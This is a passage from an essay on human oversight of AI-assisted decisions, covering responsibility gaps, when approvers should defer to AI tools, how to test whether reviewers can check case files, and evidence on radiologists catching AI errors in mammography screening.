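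Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would drop the idea of a responsibility gap. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) argues that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others like them. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) calls the concept of a gap "incoherent". The concept does seem contradictory, because a gap is supposed to be a case in which blame is appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for it. If nobody meets them, it is unclear what makes blame appropriate. One can avoid the contradiction by saying that the harm only *seems* to call for blame, but then the gap may be only a mistaken feeling.

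They think the real problem is a *control gap*, a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have. The referee is in this position because her signature causes the denial, but she has no way to prevent a wrong one. On this view, the agency should give her that control before anyone is hurt, or reduce the risk by some other means.

The difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier compared AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken proper precautions, and proposed that failures should be as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers set the standard. They note that courts used to rely on doctors to define negligent medicine, but have been moving away from that because professional opinion can serve the profession's interests.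 The same objection applies if the vendor decides when a control gap is closed. Some claimants will also wrongly lose their benefits even if the error rate is acceptable.

Even if there is a responsibility gap, someone might close it by volunteering. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, compares taking responsibility to making a promise. A promise creates an obligation simply because someone chooses to make it, and on one influential view this power exists because it serves important human interests. Kiener argues that people harmed by AI also have an important interest in being owed an explanation and, where appropriate, an apology, rather than having their injury treated as just another insurance claim. On this view, a person can make herself answerable by declaring that she is, even after the harm.

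She cannot make herself blameworthy by declaring it, because whether she deserves blame depends only on whether she is at fault. Kiener also limits the power to volunteer to people who had some part in developing or using the system, because an offer from a stranger would be arbitrary and might insult the victim.

An approver qualifies, since hardly anyone is closer to the outcome. But signing is not much of a free choice when the job requires it. Kiener raises this problem against Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who wanted military commanders to accept blame in advance for whatever their robots did. A commander who must accept has no real control over the burden, but letting her refuse can leave nobody responsible. Kiener's version is fairer because owing an explanation is a lighter burden than punishment, but it still depends on somebody being willing. A willing referee may not know why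 the draft left out the phone number, but she can find out, apologise and ask for the appeal to be reopened.

Kiener's later *AI and Responsibility* goes further and argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Baum and colleagues agree that the user of an AI agent and the company that supplied it can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. They regard who must answer first as a tractable governance question, but it may not feel tractable to a claimant when the agency and the vendor each refer them to the other.

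In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher sees some value in responsibility gaps because some decisions do moral harm whichever option is chosen. An example would be deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator when both need it. Holding a person responsible for such a choice burdens her with guilt and other people's anger, and handing it to a machine could spare her. But most benefit and asylum claims are not tragic in this sense, because the law gives an answer if someone gets the facts right. Requiring a person's approval also removes the relief Danaher hopes for, because the decision still carries the approver's name even though the machine made most of it.

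### Deferring to a better judge

There is also a case for approving a decision prepared by AI without checking it. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand discuss Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people hand tasks to autonomous technologies to gain more control. An agency that lets an AI system read its transcripts gives up some control over each file but may gain control over how many people receive the wrong decision.

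*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the reasoning, which philosophers call the track-record argument. If another judge is reliably better than you, you will be right most often if you adopt that judge's conclusions without mixing in your own opinion. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 appeals, the tool recommends the right result in 900, a referee working alone would reach it in 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases, and the tool will be right in 180 of those. A referee who always follows the tool gets 900 right. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 850 right, so 50 fewer people get a correct decision. Overriding the tool improves her results only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it.

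On these figures it would be irresponsible for her to override the tool on a hunch. Lange nevertheless rejects the view that an AI's conclusion should simply replace the user's own reasons. A system with an excellent record may still have missed something the user knows, and its record tempts her to assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. It also shows none of the hesitation that might make her doubt a human expert. Lange therefore recommends deferring by default but holding back in four circumstances:

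- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- an equally reliable source disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

An approver who has only the case file will struggle to apply this list. She can recognise an unusual type of claim if someone has told her what the tool was tested on, and she can learn about recurring errors if the agency circulates them. But everything she knows about the worker came from the tool, so unlike a referee who held the hearing herself, she has no independent reasons to set against its recommendation. The track-record argument works best when both judges can see the same evidence, like two radiologists with one scan. When the AI system also selects the evidence, the approver loses the knowledge she needs to judge when to stop deferring.

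Lange thought few systems met the conditions for this kind of deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools came close. AI systems have become considerably more capable since then, but Lange's conditions also include continuing checks on reliability and ways to notice when something has gone wrong. An agency that wants its staff to defer has to build these, because a more capable model does not provide them.

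Matthias would not have been satisfied even then. In another footnote he wrote that if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He was right that we cannot tell from a percentage who should answer for a particular mistake, but it can still show that relying on the tool was a sensible policy.

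Suppose, then, that the referee was right to defer, and that the worker's appeal was one of the 100 that the tool got wrong. Is the referee answerable for the denial, or only for her choice to rely on the tool? David Shoemaker's theory suggests she is answerable only for that choice, because it ties answerability to a person's own judgment, and she judged the tool rather than the testimony. An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports holding her answerable for the denial too. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome, and she cannot blame the coin. The tool is a far better method than a coin, but the referee relied on it just as knowingly. If the agency required her to rely on it, the agency must answer for that choice as well.

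Duff used the story of the damaged car to distinguish a justification from an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies the blame. The referee can justify her policy of deferring, but she can at most excuse the denial, because the worker should have won. She needs an excuse only because she is also answerable for the denial. Deciding the claim was her job, and on Baum and colleagues' account the right to an answer remains even if nobody can reconstruct what the AI system's output was based on. Kiener's (2025) book defends answerability without fault, starting from a puzzle about a lorry driver. In Bernard Williams's original example, the driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him, but we would think badly of him if he felt it had nothing to do with him.

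An approver who defers to the tool is therefore still answerable for the decision, but she can explain only why she deferred. If the tool is right in nine appeals out of ten, she had a good reason to rely on it, but that does not tell the worker why she lost her benefits over three missed shifts. An agency that asks its referees to defer should make sure that someone can open the transcript and answer that question when the worker asks.

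## Testing whether an approver can check the case file

Before anyone loses a benefit, an agency can test whether its approvers are able to check a case file. Each test has to cover one person and one duty because, as with the Nevada referees, two people given the same draft may know very different amounts about the case.

### Matching the duty to the person

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, use the term *oversight asymmetry* for the position of someone who must verify and correct an AI system's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so. They compare five elements:

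- the responsibility assigned to the reviewer;
- the verification demand, meaning the work it takes to establish that the output is right;
- her access to the records and background knowledge she needs;
- the time she really has;
- her authority to make a problem count once she has found it.

A shortage of knowledge, time or authority is enough on its own to create an asymmetry if it stops the reviewer from finding or correcting an error. For example, an extra hour does not help a reviewer who cannot open the medical record. If a reviewer has what she needs, a heavy responsibility, an AI error or a complaint about workload is not a sign of asymmetry.

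The evidence behind the concept is thin. Atiku and colleagues developed it from 64 public Reddit threads, mostly about sending patients home from hospital. Only seven concerned AI-assisted documentation or communication, and nobody has tested the concept on a deployed system. The concept is best treated as a good list of things to look at.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly asks institutions to specify who reviews an AI-assisted decision, when, with what information and power to override, and how they record the review. An organisation could turn these ideas into a procedure:

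1. Name the approver and write down what she must check. "Reviews the file" is too vague to test. "Confirms that the facts supporting a denial match the medical record" is specific enough.
2. List the errors that this duty covers and note where each would be visible.
3. Ask a competent person to do the check properly on several real files, and time it.
4. Compare the result with the records, expertise and minutes that the named approver has on a busy day.
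5. Find out what happens when she disagrees, both in a single case and when the same fault keeps coming back.
6. If a shortage would stop her from catching or correcting one of the errors, fix it or give that error to somebody else.

This procedure shows only whether the approver could catch an error. To learn whether she actually catches errors, the organisation also has to test how staff respond to incorrect AI advice, as *From model failure to system harm* recommends.

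### Two other lists of conditions

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen have proposed four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, reviewers must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, be entitled to dispute its advice and be able to intervene. Three of Atiku and colleagues' elements cover nearly the same requirements. The other two, the duty and the work it demands, provide a standard for judging whether those requirements are met, because nobody can say whether 40 minutes is enough time without knowing what the approver has to check.

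Van de Sande and colleagues separate the authority to object from the ability to change the outcome. In one of the Reddit threads, a poster described how a newborn was discharged from intensive care although nurses and doctors considered it unsafe. Every nurse declined to sign, but this did not stop the discharge, because the nurse manager completed the paperwork. In another thread, a nurse practitioner could not discharge a child without a senior doctor's review. She had less formal power than someone who signs alone, but her concerns would reach someone who could act on them.

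Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, would call the nurses' refusal a "pseudo-option", an option that only seems to influence the result. They argue that an effective overseer needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person who also intends to do the job properly.

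Atiku and colleagues use "responsible" to mean having an assigned duty, while Sterz and colleagues use it to mean something close to meeting the knowledge and control conditions for blame. An approver who cannot see the source record is responsible in the first sense but not the second, which is why her position is unfair.

Self-control and intentions matter because an approver with the right records, enough time and full authority may still approve cases without checking them. She may be bored or exhausted, or her employer may judge her by the number of cases she closes. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who must file a report whenever they override the system may stop overriding it. The University of Kent article makes a similar point about workflows in which approval takes one click and rejection takes several steps. The fifth step of the procedure should therefore include counting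 the clicks and forms needed to approve a case and to reject one.

### A disability claim with four errors

The US Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses using AI to help the officials who decide such cases. Suppose a hotel cleaner with a damaged disc in her back applies for disability benefits. An AI system processes 600 pages of medical records and drafts a four-page recommendation to deny the claim, on the ground that she could do a desk job that involves sitting for six hours a day. An examiner has 40 minutes for the file and must confirm the facts that support the recommendation.

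The draft contains four errors. The times in the table are assumptions, and an agency would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Error | Where it is visible | What the examiner would have to do | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft includes a doctor's finding that the cleaner can sit for two hours a day, but concludes that she can do a job that needs six. | In the draft itself | Compare the findings with the conclusion | 5 minutes |
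| The draft gives less pain as her reason for stopping strong painkillers. According to page 212 of the record, they made her stomach bleed. | In the source record supplied with the draft | Look up the eight statements on which the denial depends, using page references | 16 minutes |
| According to the draft, no specialist has examined her since 2024. A pain clinic did so last month, but its report never reached the agency. | Only outside the file | Ring the cleaner, ask who has treated her and request any missing reports | 10 minutes, then weeks of waiting |
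| The draft describes her flare-ups as occasional. Notes from 31 appointments, taken together, show that they keep her in bed about five days a month. | In the record, but not in the time available | Read all 600 pages and count the days | 10 hours |

The examiner can catch the contradiction about sitting just by reading the draft attentively. Real AI systems make this kind of mistake. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial note-taking products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. If the examiner misses the contradiction, it is fair to blame her, as long as she actually had her 40 minutes.

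Software can help with this kind of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that checks food-assistance files for disagreements between the documents, the caseworker's entries and the calculations. The simulation assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. An agency should measure this rate before relying on it.

The error about the painkillers is harder to notice because people often stop taking painkillers when they feel better. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a similar real case. An AI summary of a simulated patient record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not yet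 been done.

If the examiner has page references and enough time, she is to blame if she does not check the sources. Without page references, she might need ten minutes to find the source of each statement, or 80 minutes for all eight. She has only 40 minutes, so most of the blame would shift to whoever gave her the record without page references. People can do this kind of checking reasonably well under good conditions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) analyses 204 reviews of court case files. Participants sometimes relied too much on the AI but still caught most of its mistakes.

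Checking the draft against the file won't reveal the missing pain clinic report, because the draft agrees with everything in the file. If a family doctor's note mentions a referral to the clinic, the examiner had a reason to call and can fairly be blamed for not doing so. Without any such clue, blaming her would be unfair unless her agency required her to call every claimant.

The AI system could have made this error easier to see. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) examines AI systems that recommend an outcome in unemployment cases when a competent official would wait for more facts. A draft that listed the missing evidence would at least have prompted the examiner to ask for it. Other errors enter the record before the AI system receives it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tests one way this happens, using scripted medical visits with 20 deliberate interpreting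 mistakes. An examiner who speaks only English could find that a note matches the interpreter's words perfectly and still miss the interpreter's mistake.

Nobody could find the pattern of flare-ups in 40 minutes, so it would be unfair to blame the examiner for missing it. But she would be to blame for signing a statement that she had reviewed the whole record, if she did so. The managers who set the 40-minute limit have less of an excuse, particularly if they tell claimants that a person checks all the evidence.

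On these figures, the agency can reasonably ask the examiner to read the draft critically, look up the eight statements and ring the cleaner, which takes 31 minutes. It needs another way to catch the flare-ups. Suppose it then cuts her time to 20 minutes because the AI has made the work faster. Reading the draft and looking up the statements takes 21 minutes, so she would not have enough time to catch the painkiller error either. One participant in the Reddit threads predicted that administrators would use any time saved to add cases, and another that clinicians would still have to check everything. An agency can easily avoid leaving too little time for the checks if it times them before changing the quota.

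### Why omissions are harder to find

Suppose the draft had not mentioned the painkillers. The false reason gave the examiner a sentence to look up, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. She would have to start from the record, as with the asylum summaries, and would need up to ten hours to find an error that had taken a couple of minutes to check.

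Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues, which found invented content in 2 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries and omissions in 25. Counts depend heavily on how thoroughly people search. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) built a tool that proposes possible omissions, and two clinicians reviewed its proposals for 25 hospital admissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each, counting any that at least one clinician confirmed.

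It is less clear that people are worse at noticing omissions when they have both texts in front of them, though AI checkers certainly are. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. But Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the 20 doctors were editing AI-drafted replies to patients, and each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of them. These messages are short, so the extra difficulty of omissions probably comes from having to search the record, which takes more work as the record gets longer.

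Fox and colleagues improved the AI judges by having the system list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. Their two methods still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with errors. An examiner could do something similar by writing down, before she opens the draft, what any claim about a back injury should cover, such as how long the claimant can sit and how many days a month they spend in bed. If the draft has no figure for days in bed, she knows to search for one.

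Software that highlights possible omissions can help too, though less with long files. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 reviews of medical summaries by clinicians who had the source text beside them. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 60.3% with the software's flags. Including omissions that only the software flagged raised the total to 79.0%. The reviews took no longer with the flags. But for the longer and more heavily condensed documents, the software flagged between 62% and 72% of the source sentences. If it flagged a similar share of the cleaner's 600 pages, the examiner would still have to read most of the file.

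### When links and explanations help

Atiku and colleagues argue that source links and explanations improve oversight only if the reviewer has the expertise, time and authority to use them. They call this *contingent transparency*. In the cleaner's case, page references cut the time needed to look up eight statements from 80 minutes to 16. Several participants in one Reddit thread said that an AI summary was useful because it linked to the original notes. A clinician who always checked the summaries and added missing details estimated that the tool still at least halved the time spent.

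Links can also make a wrong statement more convincing. Suppose the draft calls the flare-ups occasional and links to two appointments at which the cleaner mentioned a single bad day. The examiner follows the links, sees that they are accurate, and signs with more confidence than before, although the other 29 appointments suggest otherwise. A link shows that some evidence supports a statement, but the AI system chose which evidence to show. A list of every entry that mentions a flare-up would be more useful to her than two selected examples.

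An AI system can invent reasons as well as facts. The false account of the diabetes medication, for example, made the change of dose look sensible. In other cases the system gives no reason, and links cannot supply one. A rehabilitation clinician on Reddit described a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs without explaining an unusual combination of painkillers. A link to the medication record would only have shown which drugs the patient had received.

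An explanation helps the examiner when it is specific enough to check. The examiner can test a statement such as "She can sit for six hours, according to the examination on page 140" in two minutes, but "The medical evidence does not support the claim" doesn't identify any particular evidence to check. Even with a specific explanation, she should look at the evidence before the recommendation if she can, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have seen a system's answer tend to notice the information that fits it.

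Explanations can also help the claimant find errors that the examiner cannot see. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* includes a sample letter telling a disability claimant that her evidence did not establish that she was unable to do sedentary work. Any of the four errors in the cleaner's file could lead to that sentence. But the letter also has a space for the evidence she would need to win an appeal. If the agency uses that space to tell the cleaner that it has no specialist's report since 2024, she can send the pain clinic's report.

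## Medical images that AI reads first

A radiologist who approves an AI system's reading of a scan has a better chance of catching its mistakes than the disability examiner or the unemployment referee. She has the source record, the scan itself, on her screen, and she has trained for years to read scans without help. If people can reliably catch an AI's mistakes anywhere, they should be able to here. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because many programmes already had two radiologists read every mammogram and could give one of those readings to an AI.

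### Three ways to share the reading

When the AI reads first, it marks suspicious areas on the image, and a radiologist then keeps, deletes or adds marks. This is the usual arrangement when AI prepares a decision and a person approves it. Its drawback is that the radiologist sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

An AI can also work as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Independence is useful because people and AI systems tend to miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which they disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers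 the AI missed and 21 mm for the cancers people missed.

In triage, the AI's score determines how much human attention an image gets. A low-risk mammogram might go to one radiologist instead of two. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested an eye-screening workflow in which no ophthalmologist looks at images that the AI classes as negative, so nobody can catch a disease the AI missed. No person approves the result for those patients, and the people who set the AI's threshold must answer for it.

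### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the AI-first arrangement in Strasbourg on mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. A commercial AI system and five radiologists each did a first reading. Four other radiologists then read every case with a first reader's marks visible. Random assignment determined whether the marks came from the AI or a colleague, and whether the second reader knew which. The experiment produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

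The AI alone classified 74.0% of the breasts correctly, while the first radiologists averaged 84.5%. It found about as many cancers as they did but marked many more healthy breasts. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. (The paper's abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but the results section shows it is the figure after human review.) The second readers improved the AI's results considerably, but the AI and a radiologist together still did worse than the average first radiologist reading alone.

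The paper also shows what happened to each kind of first reading, with the AI's and the radiologists' readings combined.

| First reading | Number | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 corrected (38%), 32 still missed |
| Marked a healthy breast as suspicious | 394 | 193 corrected (49%), 201 still marked |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 kept, 13 dismissed (4%) |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 943 kept, 55 wrongly marked (6%) |

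The *catch rate*, the share of the preparer's errors that the approver detects and corrects, was 48% here. The *false override rate*, the share of correct recommendations that the approver changes for the worse, was 5%. Correct first readings were much more common than wrong ones, so even at this low rate the second readers spoiled 68 correct results, while correcting 213 wrong ones. These rates are approximate, because the first readings in the table are less accurate overall than would be expected from the separate figures for the AI and the radiologists.

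Second readers were more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. The difference came mainly from second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. Readers corrected 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

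Second readers did much less to reduce missed cancers. The share of cancers found rose from 84.3% to 90.7% when a second reader followed a colleague, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% when one followed the AI. This is partly because second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked. In six of the 13 cases, they did not know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of AI can't fully explain the dismissals. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, and the AI's frequent false alarms may have made readers too quick to dismiss its marks.

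The second readers' correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they were told who had read the images first. These figures appear to be shares of all readings, not of the errors, because they match 60 and 84 corrections in two groups of 440 readings. The difference suggests that an organisation should always label AI-prepared work, including work that a colleague passes on.

The rates would not apply to ordinary screening, where only about six women in a thousand have cancer and radiologists can usually compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Sossavi and colleagues calculated that at that prevalence the radiologists would recall 208 of every 1,000 women for more tests after an AI-first reading and 168 after a human-first one. Both rates are several times higher than those in the German and Swedish screening programmes. The comparison between AI-first and human-first reading is more reliable,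 because the same radiologists did both under random assignment.

### Cancers that the AI does not mark

When the AI fails to mark a cancer on a mammogram, that is an omission, like a fact left out of the summary in the disability claim. Finding an omission there could mean reading 600 pages, but a mammogram takes less than a minute to read, so a missing mark ought to matter much less.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often on these images with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

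The readers handled false alarms better. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with its help and 21% without. They seem to have questioned the AI's marks but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. However, every reader did the unaided round first, and if they had simply become more willing to call mammograms healthy in the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The AI was wrong in almost half of the test cases, far more often than in practice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers called it a pilot study and asked people to interpret it with care.

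Another eye-tracking study, publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because an AI that directs a radiologist's attention will help her when it marks the right place and may hinder her when the cancer is elsewhere.

In the best-known earlier experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing an AI's suggested rating, which was sometimes wrong. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of expertise less accurate. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. A wrong rating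 is not always a missed cancer, so these drops probably overstate the danger to patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and similar work and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Experience seems to protect readers better against the AI's false alarms than against its misses. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Ten of the scans had a false AI alarm. Trainees were certain that the falsely marked spot had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way. But the trainees also gained the most from the AI, since they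 found only 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Those consequences depend partly on how juries view radiologists who overrule an AI. A radiologist in this position has the image and may have read it correctly, but she does not feel free to act on her own judgement.

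### When the AI gets worse

An approver might also have to notice that the tool has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with recorded heart sounds. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and 19 doctors still working under supervision. Participants judged whether each sound was normal or abnormal, with unlimited replays and a recommendation from an AI they were told was 96% accurate. Its recommendations were actually right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Every block used the same ten recordings in a different order, so the task did not get harder.

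The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants overruled the AI in 58% of cases and accepted its wrong answer in the other 42%. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not help, although many people recommend it as a safeguard. These participants scored 52% in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still hear the difference. Some gave a correct answer, saw that the AI disagreed and changed it. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI,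 perhaps because they remembered the advertised 96%.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. The experiment probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many participants had little experience and none could examine a patient. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant this as a further warning, but it may have confused people.

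Real tools do change, though usually less dramatically. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The data from these sites differed enough from the earlier evaluation data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. A radiologist who sees one mammogram at a time is unlikely to notice such a shift. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice it because they can follow results across many patients.

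### Better results for the population

The large screening trials are much more encouraging. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious findings for them. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

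*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, gives the trial's final results. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the difference as 12% fewer, or 82 against 93. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI support did not make interval cancers substantially more common, but not that it made them rarer. The result for sensitivity is stronger. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.

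None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes, so some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women who had them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. AI support also raised detection in Korea, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

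These results are consistent with radiologists becoming worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 women with breast cancer attend screening, and that the AI marks 850 of the cancers. Without AI, radiologists would find 640 of those 850 and 105 of the other 150, or 745 in all. With AI, they find 765 of the marked cancers but only 60 of the unmarked ones, or 825 in all. Finding 80 more cancers is a very good reason to adopt the AI. But radiologists now find only 40% of the cancers the AI misses, down from 70%, which is about as large a drop as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. At least 45 women have a cancer that was missed with AI but that a radiologist working alone would have found.

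A programme can try to keep the benefit and limit this loss by showing the AI's result only after the radiologist's own judgement, as a check on it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software had a "safety net" that showed an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts was not yet known.

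The same software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on mammograms without a tag or an alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to prevent unnecessary recalls. The AI presumably picked out the easiest images, so reading them quickly may have been sensible. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among them. AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. This comparison is weaker evidence than MASAI's, because radiologists chose when to use the AI and the researchers had to correct for that choice statistically.

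Radiologists can also give an independent AI too little weight. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the consensus meeting recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. That is about five cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone and ten per 1,000 flagged by the AI alone. The meeting may have missed other cancers, but those that only the AI flagged may also have been harder for a person to see.

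### Reports that AI drafts

AI systems now also draft the written report on a scan, and a radiologist edits and signs the draft while viewing the image. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) describes a study led from Northwestern University in Chicago, where radiologists used such drafts for X-rays in their daily work. They completed their reports more efficiently, with no decline in clinical quality.

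Time savings are less consistent across the wider literature. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* and judged none to be at low risk of bias. In one comparison of chest X-ray reports, experts accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', with missed-finding rates of 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. In a study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but radiologists spent longer editing when the AI had drafted the report's conclusions. The studies reported errors too inconsistently for the review to estimate how many remain after a radiologist edits the report.

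It is also hard to say what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists checked the same reports. They identified 369 errors or omissions in the AI's reports, but 295 of these (80%) were each noted by only one of the three. On average, each radiologist therefore noted between 40% and 47% of the full list. The three agreed even less often about errors in reports that radiologists had written. Some of these differences may be matters of judgement rather than oversights. Either way, a hospital that relies on one radiologist's signature should expect a second radiologist to want further changes.

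### What the radiologist can answer for

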